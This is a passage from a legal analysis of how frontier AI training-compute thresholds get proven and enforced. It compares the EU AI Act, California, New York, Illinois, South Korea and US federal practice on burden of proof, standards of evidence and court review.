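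The Midas Project disputed both parts of this answer. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified its intent in the safety report published with the model. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the wording did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project also argued that OpenAI could not prove that the model lacked long-range autonomy, because an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure this ability.

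If the Midas Project is right about the wording, OpenAI needed the safeguards whether or not the model had long-range autonomy. If OpenAI is right, a court would have to decide whether the model had that autonomy when the company released it, which is much harder to establish than a compute total. The court would have to rely on proxy tests that OpenAI chose and the judgement of OpenAI's own staff, unless the state brought in its own experts and got access to the model as it was in February.

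The allegation does not establish a violation, but it is serious enough that someone other than OpenAI should assess it. A safety report published at release is a poor place to clarify a rule, because by then the company knows which interpretation it needs in order to comply. SB 53 allows developers to change their frameworks if they publish any material change and a justification within 30 days. A court might therefore also have to decide whether OpenAI had explained its old rule or adopted a new one.

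The Midas Project cannot bring that case because only the Attorney General can sue for penalties. Bonta's office told Fortune in February that it was committed to enforcing state law but would not confirm or deny an investigation. No authority appears to have announced a finding on the allegation since then, and the November lawsuit is reportedly about the Hugging Face attack.

### New York: registration and a hearing

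New York will have an official who can decide the question without going to court. Section 1428 of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* bars a large frontier developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a disclosure statement. Developers file the statement with a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which supervises the state's banks and insurers. They must renew it every two years, or earlier if the model changes owner or the information changes materially.

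The developer decides first, because it has to recognise that it is a large frontier developer before it files a statement. The Act lists what goes in the statement, which is the company's names, addresses, major owners and contacts, but not its compute or revenue. The office designs the form, though, and can ask for more. It could require each company to state its largest total of training compute and explain how it calculated that figure, which would make a later dispute much easier to resolve.

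If a company doesn't file, the office can fine it $1,000 a day after giving notice and holding a hearing. The office would first have to find that the company was above both the compute and the revenue thresholds, so it could become the first official body to decide those facts. The same daily fine applies to false information in a statement. At that rate, a company's fines would take almost three years to reach $1 million, the maximum that New York's Attorney General can seek in court for a first violation of the main duties. The maximum for each later violation is $3 million.

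The Attorney General does not have to wait for the office, so a court could decide whether a developer is covered either before or after the office does.

The penalty clause applies to a person who operates a "large frontier model", but the Act never defines that term. The office will presumably read it as a frontier model belonging to a large frontier developer, and a court would probably agree, because that reading fits the filing duty the clause enforces. A company facing the fine would still have a reason to raise the missing definition.

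The Act also applies only to frontier models that are developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York. A chatbot open to users in the state would surely be covered. A developer that trained a model outside New York and used it only in its own offices in another state could argue that it had nothing to register.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the department's rulemaking and enforcement authority as broad. The office can adopt rules to implement the Act and consider further reporting requirements. It could probably decide whether synthetic data count towards the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, a question that California has left to its courts. It could not change the threshold, which the statute sets.

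The office must also publish a list of the large frontier developers that have filed. If a company is missing from the list, journalists and rivals will have a reason to ask why, but the list will not show whether the company was required to file. New York does not require an independent audit, so no auditor will check this either.

### Illinois: an auditor, but only for some questions

Illinois has copied New York's registration system, including the $1,000 daily fine, the public list and the undefined term "large frontier model". Developers file with the state's emergency management agency and renew every year. Under the enacted text, only the Attorney General can enforce the main penalties, but the agency can impose the daily fine itself after a hearing. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) omits the agency's role and describes enforcement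 as exclusively the Attorney General's job. In Illinois too, the developer decides first, and the agency or a court makes the first official finding.

Illinois is the first state to require large frontier developers to have an annual independent audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The duty starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company becomes a large frontier developer, whichever is later. For example, if a company that already has a frontier model first passes $500 million in annual revenue in 2028, it becomes a large frontier developer on 1 January 2029 and its audit duty starts on 1 April.

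The audit covers compliance with "this Section", which means Section 10 and not, as Latham & Watkins describe it, the whole Act. Section 10 contains only the rules on safety frameworks, transparency reports, internal risk assessments, truthful statements and the audit itself. The definitions and the registration duty are elsewhere in the Act. The Illinois General Assembly therefore did not expressly ask auditors to test whether a company is a large frontier developer.

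A company that denies the law covers it will not hire an auditor, so the state cannot use audits to discover unregistered developers. The Attorney General could sue the company for failing to hire one, and the court would have to decide whether the company was covered.

An auditor could still test whether a particular model is covered. Suppose a registered company has one model that everyone accepts is above the threshold, then releases a second that it says took 9.8 × 10²⁵ operations. Section 10 requires a transparency report for every new frontier model, but the company doesn't publish one for the second. The auditor must describe any material deviation from Section 10, and would have to check the second model's total to know whether the missing report is one.

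The Act gives auditors access to all materials reasonably necessary for their work, which in this example should include the training logs. The company can require them to read the logs on its premises and restrict copying and note-taking. These limits protect trade secrets, but they would make a long calculation harder to check afterwards.

The auditor's conclusion would not bind anyone. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the company must send a redacted copy to the agency and the Attorney General, and either could use it as a reason to investigate.

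### The federal position

For a little over a year, AI companies had a federal duty to report training compute. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 imposed it under the Defense Production Act, a Cold War statute that lets the president collect information from industry. Companies had to tell the Department of Commerce about models they had trained, or planned to train, with more than 10²⁶ operations, including how they protected the weights and how the models performed in safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10²³.

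Under this system, too, a company first had to recognise that it was covered. The department proposed a regulation in September 2024 that would have made the reports quarterly, but had not adopted it when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

The main federal measures since then have been voluntary. Latham & Watkins report that Trump signed an order in June 2026 setting up a voluntary government review of new frontier models. In September, according to CBS News, leaders of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord with him that commits them to "robust internal controls". As of December 2026, no binding federal rule appears to require developers to report their training compute, and Congress does not appear to have passed a frontier AI law.

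Trump also signed an order in 2025 aimed at blocking state AI safety laws. An executive order does not normally override a state statute unless Congress has given the president that power, so the order alone does not remove the states' thresholds, though a federal statute could. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, and Illinois lets developers follow a federal standard instead of its own if the state agency has approved that standard as equivalent. The agency can approve only a standard that requires independent audits, and a voluntary review does not require them.

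### South Korea: the ministry investigates

Under South Korea's AI Basic Act, the Ministry of Science and ICT makes the first official finding, but the developer must first assess its own system. It has more to assess than an American developer does, because it must consider the criteria on state-of-the-art technology and fundamental rights as well as compute. A developer could accept the compute figure and still argue that its system does not meet one of the other criteria. The ministry would then have to make a judgement, because training logs could not resolve the dispute.

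A developer that meets all the criteria must identify and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and send the ministry the results. Companies can ask the ministry in advance whether a system counts as "high-impact AI", a separate class based on uses such as medical devices and loan screening, but the Act has no equivalent procedure for the compute-based class.

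Under Article 40, the ministry can open a fact-finding investigation when it discovers or suspects a breach, or receives a report of one. It can demand records from the company and send officials into its offices to examine books and documents. Since suspicion is enough, a developer could not keep investigators out by insisting that it was below 10²⁶ FLOP. For a compute dispute, these powers are stronger than the European Commission's written requests, at least when the records are in Korea, but a foreign developer's training logs are likely to be elsewhere.

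If the ministry finds a breach, it can order the company to stop or correct it. A company that breaches the compute-based safety duties can be fined only if it disobeys such an order, and the maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000. The ministry must therefore determine the facts before the company can be fined.

The ministry has said it will not impose fines for at least one year from 22 January 2026. It has also said that during this grace period it will investigate only serious cases, such as those involving deaths or human rights violations. A dispute about whether a model used slightly more or less than 10²⁶ FLOP would not normally qualify. The Act's duties still apply during the grace period, but the ministry is unlikely to check developers' own assessments before late January 2027 at the earliest.

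### Who moves first

The developer makes the first assessment in all five systems. The systems differ in whether the developer must tell anyone the result and in who can overrule it.

| System | Developer's first step if it thinks it is covered | First official finding | Can an independent auditor test coverage? |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Notifies the Commission within two weeks | The Commission | No audit duty, but experts appointed by the Commission can evaluate the model |
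| California | Publishes the required documents | A court, if the Attorney General sues | No audit duty |
| New York, from 2027 | Registers with the state office | The office after a hearing, or a court | No audit duty |
| Illinois, from 2027 | Registers with the state agency | The agency after a hearing, or a court | From 2028, for individual models but not expressly for the company |
| South Korea | Sends the ministry the results of its safety measures | The ministry | No audit duty |

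Suppose a large developer operating in all these places has used 1.03 × 10²⁶ operations but counts only 9.7 × 10²⁵ because it leaves out synthetic data. In the EU the difference hardly matters, since both totals are about ten times the threshold. In California the developer can remain silent until the Attorney General suspects enough to send a subpoena, and its own count stands unless a court rejects it. New York's office could challenge the same silence at a hearing, with a penalty of $1,000 a day, and might already have a counting rule to apply. South Korea's ministry could send officials to inspect the records, but the developer would pay no fine for miscounting if it then obeyed the ministry's order.

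## Who must prove the fact, and how strong must the evidence be?

A developer that wants to keep its model out of the EU's systemic-risk class can deny that training compute passed 10²⁵ FLOP, that the model has high-impact capabilities, or that it poses systemic risk. The European Commission probably has to prove that compute passed the threshold. The developer has to disprove the other two claims, and under the Commission's guidelines it needs strong evidence to rebut the presumption of high-impact capabilities.

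### Proving the compute figure

A developer's notification to the Commission must show that the model meets the threshold, so the burden of proof matters mainly when a developer doesn't notify and the Commission thinks it should have. The AI Act sets neither a burden nor a standard of proof for that case. Under Article 52, in the European Commission's online edition, the Commission can designate an unnotified model if it "becomes aware" that the model presents systemic risks, which suggests that it needs evidence before it acts. General EU law supports this reading, since an authority that imposes duties on a company must normally prove the facts it relies on. The presumption about capabilities doesn't settle who must prove the compute figure, because it applies only once someone has shown that compute exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP.

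Merger control is the best guide to the standard of proof. In *Commission v CK Telecoms* (2023), the Court of Justice held that the Commission must show that a merger is more likely than not to harm competition, and rejected the stricter test that the General Court had applied. Like blocking a merger, designating a model regulates a company without punishing it, so the same standard probably applies to a compute figure.

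A developer cannot defeat the Commission just by saying nothing. In *Aalborg Portland* (2004), a case about a cement cartel, the Court of Justice accepted that one side's evidence can be strong enough to call for an explanation, and that the other side may lose if it gives none. Suppose the Commission has bills for 9 million H100 chip-hours, which may or may not be enough for 10²⁵ FLOP. A developer that used half of those hours to run a chatbot can produce logs to show it. If the developer refuses to explain the hours, and the model's size also suggests a total above the threshold, the Commission would have a decent case.

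The General Court took a similar approach to a disputed user count in October 2026. Technius, which runs the adult site Stripchat, had reported about 31 million monthly users in the EU, below the Digital Services Act's threshold of 45 million. It had deducted 49% of its visitors, saying they left after viewing one page. The Commission found that the underlying data already excluded most such visits, dropped the deduction and arrived at about 62 million. The Legal 500's *European General Court Addresses User Calculations Under The Digital Services Act* (2026) explains that the Commission can reject a company's figure if it gives sufficient reasons, and does not have to work out a better deduction if the company has not.

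A developer might likewise deduct 40% from its chip-hours for failed experiments that it had already left out of its logs. The Commission could then remove the deduction without calculating a replacement. The analogy is weaker for a free open-source model exempt from the documentation duty, because its developer may never have had to keep the figures.

Rules about proof do not resolve disagreements about what the law counts. Whether private synthetic data belong in the total is a legal question, which a court would decide for itself regardless of who had the burden of proof.

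The Commission needs stronger evidence to fine a developer for failing to notify than to designate a model. EU courts apply the presumption of innocence to large competition fines and give the company the benefit of any doubt, and they would probably do the same for these fines. The Commission could therefore have enough evidence to designate a model but too little to fine its developer, even though both decisions depend on the same compute figure.

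### Disproving capability and risk

Once the European Commission has established the compute figure, its guidelines put the burden on the provider to present evidence that the presumption of high-impact capabilities should not apply to its model. The Commission will then assess whether the provider's arguments are sufficiently substantiated and "manifestly calling into question this presumption". It will also consider how far the model is above the threshold, so a provider whose model is at 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP has a better chance of rebutting the presumption than one whose model is at 3 × 10²⁶.

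The word "manifestly" comes from the Digital Markets Act (DMA), a 2022 law that restricts how the largest online platforms treat their customers and competitors. Two years later, legislators left it out of Article 52 of the AI Act, requiring only "sufficiently substantiated arguments", so a developer could argue that they meant to set a lower standard. The Commission can answer that the two provisions otherwise share much of their wording, including the requirement that a company's case be exceptional. Both arguments are reasonable, and no court has yet decided between them.

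A developer can also accept that its model is among the most capable but deny that it poses systemic risk. The Act defines systemic risk partly by its significant impact on the EU market, through either the model's reach or foreseeable harm to things like public health and security. A developer might argue that its model has neither the reach nor the foreseeable harm, for example because only a dozen universities receive it and it is mainly good at proving theorems. The developer bears the burden of proof here too, because Article 52 requires it to "demonstrate" the absence of systemic risk. The "manifestly" test in the guidelines, however, covers only arguments about capability.

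Article 52 is unclear about how much a developer must demonstrate. The Commission must reject the developer's arguments if they are not sufficiently substantiated "and" the developer has failed to show that the model poses no systemic risk. Read literally, this makes rejection mandatory only when both conditions hold. If the arguments were well supported but fell short of proof, the Commission would not have to reject them, but the article does not require it to accept them either.

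No compute presumption applies when the Commission designates a model under Annex XIII, so the Commission has the burden there.

### TikTok and the "manifestly" test

Under the DMA, the Commission designates companies as "gatekeepers" if businesses depend on their platforms to reach customers. The law presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if it meets both of these thresholds. The company must have either an EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three years or a worldwide market value of at least €75 billion. Its platform must also have had at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU in each of the last three years.

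ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, accepted that it passed the thresholds but argued that it was not a gatekeeper. The Commission rejected its arguments and designated it as one in September 2023. ByteDance sued, and the General Court of the European Union ruled against it in *Bytedance Ltd v European Commission* (2024).

ByteDance had argued that the Commission should have to open a market investigation, a fuller inquiry, whenever a company raised doubts about the presumptions. The judges held instead that a company must show "with a high degree of plausibility" that the presumptions are open to question, because the DMA uses the words "exceptionally" and "manifestly". They also said that requiring conclusive proof would be too strict. The evidence does not have to be numerical, but it must relate directly to the presumption. An AI developer could presumably rely on its model's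 architecture as well as its test scores, while an argument that the model is good for the economy would be irrelevant.

The court then rejected ByteDance's main arguments:

- **Most of its value was in China.** ByteDance's EU turnover was below €7.5 billion, and it said its worldwide value reflected Chinese business that had little to do with Europe. Wolters Kluwer's *Take a Big Basket, Everyone Looks Small* explains that the judges faulted the Commission for calling the low turnover irrelevant. ByteDance still lost the point, because it had not shown that it was unable to use money made in China to strengthen TikTok in Europe.
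- **Its users also used rival networks.** The judges thought this was to be expected, because many people had joined Facebook and Instagram before TikTok arrived and kept using them.
- **It was a challenger.** ByteDance pointed to the rapid growth of Meta's Reels and Google's Shorts, which copied TikTok's features. The court agreed that TikTok had been a challenger in 2018 but found that it had quickly strengthened its position, as Kroet (2024), in *TikTok must comply with EU Digital Markets Act*, reported. By 2022 it had 125 million users in the EU, almost three times the threshold.

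ByteDance appealed to the Court of Justice, which heard the case in May 2026. On 15 October, Advocate General Andrea Biondi, who advises the judges, recommended dismissing the appeal. The judges follow such opinions in about four out of five cases, according to The Straits Times' *Setback for TikTok as EU court adviser backs gatekeeper label*. They do not appear to have ruled by early December.

Biondi kept the General Court's standard, restating it as a requirement that a company's arguments be "genuinely compelling, with no easily identifiable weaknesses". Schrepel (2026) points out in *The DMA’s first opinion, and the case law it walked past* that Biondi also added a requirement that favours companies. If a company meets the standard, the Commission must open a market investigation before rejecting its arguments, even though the DMA says only that it "may" open one.

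### Is rebuttal nearly impossible?

At the hearing, ByteDance argued that a test this strict would make it excessively difficult for any company to rebut the presumptions. It wanted companies to be able to start with arguments backed by some evidence and prove the rest during a market investigation. Biondi's opinion would add to the difficulty by requiring a company to submit all its rebuttal evidence with its notification. Schrepel objects that competition law does the reverse on nearly every point. There, the authority must prove a breach, and a company can bring new evidence even in court.

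The Commission defends its approach by citing the need for speed. According to Courthouse News, it told the judges that the law was meant to restrain platforms before they became untouchable. ByteDance notified the Commission on 3 July 2023 and the Commission designated it on 5 September, which left about two months to examine its arguments. If every plausible doubt led to a market investigation, the thresholds would save little time compared with an ordinary competition case.

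A few companies' rebuttals have succeeded. The Commission accepted Samsung's arguments about its web browser outright, and Apple's iMessage and Microsoft's Bing, Edge and advertising service avoided designation after market investigations. The Wolters Kluwer post found that every service that reached a market investigation had avoided designation, and suggests that the Commission may open one only when it is already inclined not to designate the service. These cases show that rebuttal is possible, but they are weaker evidence that a company can succeed when the Commission is against it.

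Even when a company bears a heavy burden of proof, the Commission must get current facts right. In *Meta Platforms, Inc. v European Commission* (2026), the General Court of the European Union upheld the designation of the Messenger chat service because Meta's evidence was too weak to call the presumption into question. But it annulled the designation of Facebook Marketplace. De Bandt's *Procedural rigor meets digital regulation* explains that Meta had limited the number of listings per user in July 2023, which may have driven business sellers off the site. The Commission relied mainly on data from 2020 to 2022 and did not properly explain how businesses could still sell there.

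An AI developer whose rivals have moved ahead since it notified the Commission could cite the Marketplace judgment to ask for a comparison as of the date of the decision, not the date of notification.

The case for a quick filter is weaker under the AI Act. In the DMA, the test decides whether a market investigation follows, and the Commission works to a deadline. Article 52 of the AI Act has neither a second stage nor a deadline. A developer that notifies before training can offer only forecasts, which would be hard to make "genuinely compelling". The guidelines do suggest, though, that passing the test is enough for a developer to succeed, while a platform that passes gets only an investigation. The Commission could make the test fairer by evaluating the finished model in close cases before it rejects a developer's arguments.

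### What American law requires

In the United States, the side that brings a case normally has to prove it. If California's Attorney General sued for a penalty under SB 53, the state would have to prove by a preponderance of the evidence that the developer used more than 10²⁶ operations. That is the usual standard in California civil cases, and the statute sets no other standard for penalties.

Federal agencies generally use the same standard in formal hearings. The leading case is *Steadman v. SEC* (1981). The Securities and Exchange Commission had found that Charles Steadman, a mutual fund manager, broke antifraud rules, and it permanently barred him from working with investment advisers. He argued that such a severe penalty required clear and convincing evidence. The Supreme Court disagreed because it read the federal statute on agency hearings as requiring only a preponderance.

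State agencies matter more for frontier AI because they could make the first findings in New York and Illinois, and *Steadman* does not govern them. Illinois's general statute on agency hearings also makes a preponderance of the evidence the default standard. New York's statute requires "substantial evidence", which the state's courts treat as somewhat less than a preponderance. It normally puts the burden of proof on the party that started the case, which would be the state office for New York's fine of $1,000 a day.

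Courts mostly reserve the clear and convincing evidence standard for cases where a person could lose something more important than money, such as their liberty or their children. A company with more than $500 million in revenue would struggle to show that its case is of that kind. Legislatures can require the higher standard, as California did for a developer that claims it would have dismissed a whistleblower even without the whistleblowing.

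An agency needs much less to start asking questions. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the Supreme Court held that an agency can demand information because it suspects a breach, or just to check that a company is obeying the law. Police officers need more than that to stop someone briefly in the street. They need reasonable suspicion, which means specific facts that point to a crime. Similarly, the EU's scientific panel can send an alert when it has "reason to suspect" that a model belongs in the systemic-risk class.

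### Weighing the cost of mistakes

A preponderance standard treats wrongly finding a fact and wrongly failing to find it as equally bad. That is often reasonable when two companies are fighting over money, but less so when one mistake means unnecessary paperwork and the other leaves a dangerous model unexamined. Louis Kaplow, a law professor, argues in *Burden of Proof* (2012) that the standard should depend on the benefits and harms to society instead of being set at a fixed probability.

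A simple formula captures part of this idea. Let *p* be the probability that the model is above the threshold, *I* the cost of wrongly including a model that is below it, and *E* the cost of wrongly exempting one that is above it. If the regulator applies the duty, its expected cost from mistakes is (1 − *p*) × *I*. If it doesn't, the expected cost is *p* × *E*. Applying the duty is the cheaper choice when

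*p* > *I* / (*I* + *E*)

If the two mistakes are equally harmful, the cut-off is 50%, which is the preponderance standard. If wrongful exemption is four times as harmful as the other mistake, the cut-off falls to 20%.

If a developer reports 9.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, with the 30% margin of error that the European Commission allows, there is about a 23% chance that the true total is above the 10²⁵ threshold. The Commission attaches no probability to the margin, so this figure is based on the assumption that the true total follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) centred on the reported figure and has a 95% chance of being within 30% of it. The margin of 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP either way then equals 1.96 standard deviations, which makes one standard deviation about 1.38 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The threshold is 10²⁴ FLOP, or 0.73 standard deviations, above the reported figure, and about 23% of a normal distribution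 lies beyond that point.

This developer falls outside the class under a preponderance standard but inside it under a 20% cut-off. If wrongful exemption were only three times as bad as wrongful inclusion, the cut-off would be 25% and the developer would be outside again. Nobody has measured that ratio, so the formula is more useful for showing what people disagree about than for producing an answer.

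Better records would make the ratio matter less. If the same developer could narrow its margin to 10%, the chance of being above the threshold would fall to about 1.5%. A low cut-off therefore gives developers near the threshold a good reason to count carefully. With a 50% cut-off, this developer could keep its vague estimate without consequence.

### When developers have a reason to report low

The 23% figure optimistically assumes that the report is as likely to be too high as too low, even though a developer just below the threshold saves a good deal of money and trouble by staying there. If the regulator had reason to think that the developer had reported 10% less than its best estimate, that estimate would have been 10²⁵ FLOP and the chance of being above the threshold would be 50%.

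A developer can also mislead without falsifying anything, by choosing between honest estimates. Suppose it makes two independent estimates, one from its chips and one from the model's size, each with the same 30% margin, and reports only the lower. If that figure is 9.0 × 10²⁴, the chance that the true total exceeds the threshold rises from 23% to about 41%. Requiring developers to submit both estimates, as Erben and colleagues propose, would largely solve this problem.

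Regulators should be careful about correcting for dishonesty they only suspect. If they added 10% to every reported figure, they would penalise developers that had counted honestly and give them a reason to underreport next time. It would be better to look for signs of dishonesty in the reports themselves. For instance, if many more developers reported 9.5 × 10²⁴ than 1.05 × 10²⁵, some of them would probably be choosing their methods to stay below the threshold, and the regulator could ask the developers just below it for logs.

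Kaplow also considers how a standard of proof changes what people do before any dispute begins. If the regulator must meet a high standard, developers can more safely underreport or keep poor records. Some may stop training well short of the threshold if the standard is low, and the public then loses any benefits a larger model would have offered.

### Different standards for different duties

The consequences of a mistake depend on what the threshold fact triggers. The ratios in this table are illustrative. Courts set no official percentage for clear and convincing evidence, though lawyers often suggest about 75%.

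| Consequence | Cost of wrongful exemption relative to wrongful inclusion | Cut-off | Closest American standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to report | 9 times | 10% | Suspicion, as for opening an inquiry |
| Duty to undergo evaluation | 4 times | 20% | Reasonable suspicion |
| Restriction on release | Equal | 50% | Preponderance |
| Large fine | One third | 75% | Clear and convincing |

A report takes some of a developer's staff time and discloses information that the regulator can keep confidential. If the developer turns out to be below the threshold, the report has done little harm. An evaluation is more intrusive, because outsiders may get access to the model's weights and the company's engineers will have to help them. But it produces evidence about capability that can correct a mistaken finding that the developer is above the threshold. The developer in the example, at 23%, would have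 to submit a report and accept an evaluation.

A restriction on release can cause a developer to lose its lead over competitors and deprive customers of a useful product. Releasing a harmful model may be far worse, which seems to justify a low standard of proof, but a compute figure slightly above 10²⁵ FLOP is poor evidence that a model is harmful. A lasting restriction should therefore rest on what evaluators find, and any compute figure it depends on should be more likely true than false. Weaker evidence could justify a short delay while the evaluators finish their work.

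Authorities can usually wait for better evidence before imposing a fine, because a fine punishes something that has already happened. A preponderance of the evidence is enough for New York's fine of $1,000 a day. The EU's fine for failing to notify can reach 3% of worldwide turnover, and a penalty that large justifies something closer to clear and convincing evidence. *Steadman* shows that American courts would not require this higher standard unless the legislature did.

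The EU cannot easily match its standard of proof to each duty, because a single classification triggers all the heavier duties. If the Commission must show that compute was more likely than not above 10²⁵, it could not designate the developer in the example, where the chance is 23%. It could still treat that chance as a good reason to request the training logs.

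## How far may a court re-examine the finding, and do the duties apply meanwhile?

Suppose the European Commission obtains a developer's training logs, concludes that a model used 1.03 × 10²⁵ FLOP and designates it as posing systemic risk. The developer can challenge the decision in the EU's General Court. The judges will examine the compute figure closely, but they will defer more to the Commission if the dispute is about the model's capabilities. The stricter duties apply in the meantime unless a judge suspends them, which rarely happens.

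### What the General Court can do

A company normally has two months and ten days to ask the General Court to annul a decision. If the court finds a serious error, it annuls the decision but cannot substitute its own. The Commission can try again with better evidence, so a developer that wins because of the Commission's careless calculation may face a corrected decision a few months later. Either side can appeal to the Court of Justice, but only on points of law, so the General Court's reading of the logs is final unless it clearly distorted the evidence.

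The judges assess a decision on the facts as they stood when the Commission made it. If a company later corrects its own figures, the new figures can support a request to end the designation, but they do not normally make the original decision unlawful. The Legal 500 reports that Technius, the company behind Stripchat, recalculated its monthly users in August 2024, after its designation, at about 37 million, which would have kept it below the threshold.

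It is less clear whether a developer can rely in court on evidence that existed when the Commission made its decision but was never shown to it. EU courts have allowed this in competition cases, but in disputes about state subsidies they look mainly at what the Commission had or could have obtained. No court has decided which approach applies under the AI Act, so a developer would be wise to give the Commission every relevant log before it decides.

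A case can continue after the company has left the stricter class. The Commission ended Stripchat's designation in 2025, but the General Court still gave judgment in October 2026. InfoEUROPA's *Sentencia TGUE. Asunto T-134/24. Technius LTD/Comisión* (2026) lists the company's continuing interest in the action as one of the points covered. An AI developer might have such an interest if it faced a fine for the time its model was in the class.

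### Close review of evidence, restraint over judgement

The leading case on how closely EU judges examine an expert assessment began in 2001, when the Commission blocked the drinks-carton maker Tetra Laval from buying Sidel, which made machines for producing plastic bottles. The Commission predicted that Tetra Laval would use its strength in cartons to dominate the market for bottling machines. The General Court annulled the decision, and the Commission appealed, arguing that the judges had examined its assessment too closely.

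The Court of Justice rejected the appeal in *Tetra Laval* (C-12/03 P, 2005). It accepted that the Commission has a margin of discretion in economic matters. But judges must still check that the evidence is "factually accurate, reliable and consistent" (as quoted on Lexploria, a legal research site), includes everything relevant, and can support the Commission's conclusion. EU courts have since taken a similar approach to complex technical assessments, for example in Microsoft's 2007 case about sharing technical information with rivals.

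A compute figure usually leaves little room for discretion. If the logs record the chips, hours and utilisation, the judges can appoint an expert to check the arithmetic. They would also settle the legal question of whether private synthetic data count toward the figure.

The Commission has more discretion when the records have gaps. Suppose a developer spent 9 million H100 chip-hours on training but kept no record of utilisation. At 40% utilisation, that is about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and at 30% it is about 9.6 × 10²⁴. The judges would leave the choice of percentage to the Commission, but they would ask why it chose 40%, whether it considered the developer's evidence for 30%, and whether the size of the model supports the higher total. If the Commission had just taken the middle of the usual range of 20% to 60%, its decision would be vulnerable, because that range is weak evidence of utilisation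 on one particular cluster.

Judges should be more restrained when reviewing a finding about a model's capability. Suppose the Commission designates a model trained with 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP because it scored 71% on a difficult coding test, on which the best models score between 74% and 78%. The developer replies that 71% is not equivalent to those scores, and that its model does far worse at mathematics. The judges can check the scores and whether every model had the same time and tools, and they can annul the decision if the Commission ignored the mathematics results. They would probably not decide whether falling three points below the top range matters, or whether coding is a better guide than mathematics.

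The Commission can lose even when a court reviews its findings with restraint. It lost the Facebook Marketplace case because of gaps in its evidence and reasoning. *EU court partially sides with Meta in blow to European Commission* (Euronews, 2026) treated the result as a setback for the regulator.

*Tetra Laval* also requires particularly good evidence when a decision depends on a prediction. Mondaq explains that the Commission had to make a prediction because the merger would have harmed competition only if Tetra Laval later extended its power into the second market. Designating a model for what it might enable people to do involves a similar prediction. The evidence requirement helps a developer less when its model's compute is above 10²⁵ FLOP, because the developer must then supply convincing forecasts of its own.

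### Wider powers over fines

Article 101 of the AI Act gives the EU courts "unlimited jurisdiction" over the Commission's fines on providers of general-purpose models, which means they can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. For example, the Commission might fine a developer €12 million for notifying it ten months late. If the judges find that the model crossed the threshold only four months before the developer notified, they can reduce the fine to €5 million themselves instead of sending the case back to the Commission.

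This power covers only the amount of the fine, so judges cannot use it to put a model in the systemic-risk class or to find a breach that the Commission did not find. But when companies challenge fines, EU courts are supposed to examine both the law and the facts in depth. In *KME* (2011), a case about a copper-tube cartel, the Court of Justice said that judges could not use the Commission's discretion as a reason for a less thorough review. A court may therefore examine the same compute count more closely if a developer challenges a fine as well as a designation. The developer also risks a higher fine, although EU courts have rarely increased one.

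### How American courts review an agency's findings

Federal courts mainly use two tests. Under the "substantial evidence" test, which applies to agency findings made after a formal hearing, the court decides whether a reasonable person could accept the evidence as adequate given the whole record, including contrary evidence. Under the "arbitrary and capricious" test, which covers most other agency decisions, the court checks whether the agency considered the relevant data and explained its choice rationally. Under either test, a judge who would have reached a different conclusion may still have to uphold the agency.

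In *Baltimore Gas* (1983), a case about the risks of storing nuclear waste, the Supreme Court said that federal courts should be at their most deferential when an agency makes scientific predictions within its area of expertise. Courts would probably defer in the same way to a federal agency's judgement about a model's dangerous capabilities.

*Loper Bright* ended courts' deference to agencies on the meaning of ambiguous federal statutes, though judges can still consider an agency's reasoning. It did not change how courts treat findings of fact, and the opinion confirms that the federal statute on judicial review requires courts to defer to agencies on facts and policy.

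*Loper Bright* does not bind state courts interpreting state statutes, but the results are similar. Suppose New York's office finds after a hearing that a company used 1.03 × 10²⁶ operations, while the company's expert says 9.7 × 10²⁵. If the two sides assumed different utilisation rates, a New York court would uphold the office's finding if substantial evidence supports it. If they disagree only about whether synthetic data count, the court can interpret the statute itself, although New York judges sometimes defer to an agency on technical terms.

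Illinois courts presume that an agency's factual findings are correct and reject them only if the opposite conclusion is clearly evident, but they decide questions of law afresh. In California, a trial court makes the first finding, and an appeals court would defer to that court on the facts.

### Facts that limit an agency's power

Some courts make an exception for "jurisdictional facts", which determine whether an agency has any power to act. They reason that an agency with limited powers could extend them by getting such a fact wrong, so a court should decide it independently.

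The American version comes from *Crowell v. Benson* (1932). A federal official, Letus Crowell, ordered Charles Benson to compensate an injured worker, Joe Knudsen, under a law for people hurt while working on navigable waters. Benson said Knudsen was not his employee at the time. The Supreme Court accepted that officials could make final findings on ordinary matters, such as how badly a worker was hurt. But it held that a court must decide for itself, on its own evidence, whether the injury happened on navigable waters and whether the worker was an employee, because the compensation law applied only if both were true.

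American courts have rarely used this part of *Crowell* since, though the Supreme Court has never formally overruled it. One difficulty is that a lawyer can describe almost any disputed fact as a condition of an agency's power. If the courts accepted every such argument, agencies would have to prove their cases again in court.

The UK Supreme Court drew a clearer distinction in *R (A) v Croydon* (2009). Two asylum seekers said they were under 18, but the London boroughs of Croydon and Lambeth had assessed them as adults. English law requires councils to house a "child in need" in certain circumstances. The judges held that the question of whether someone is a child has a right or wrong answer, however hard it is to find, so a court must decide it if the parties disagree. Whether a child is "in need" involves several value judgements, which Parliament had left to councils. A court would intervene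 on that question only if the council had acted unlawfully, for example by being irrational or unfair.

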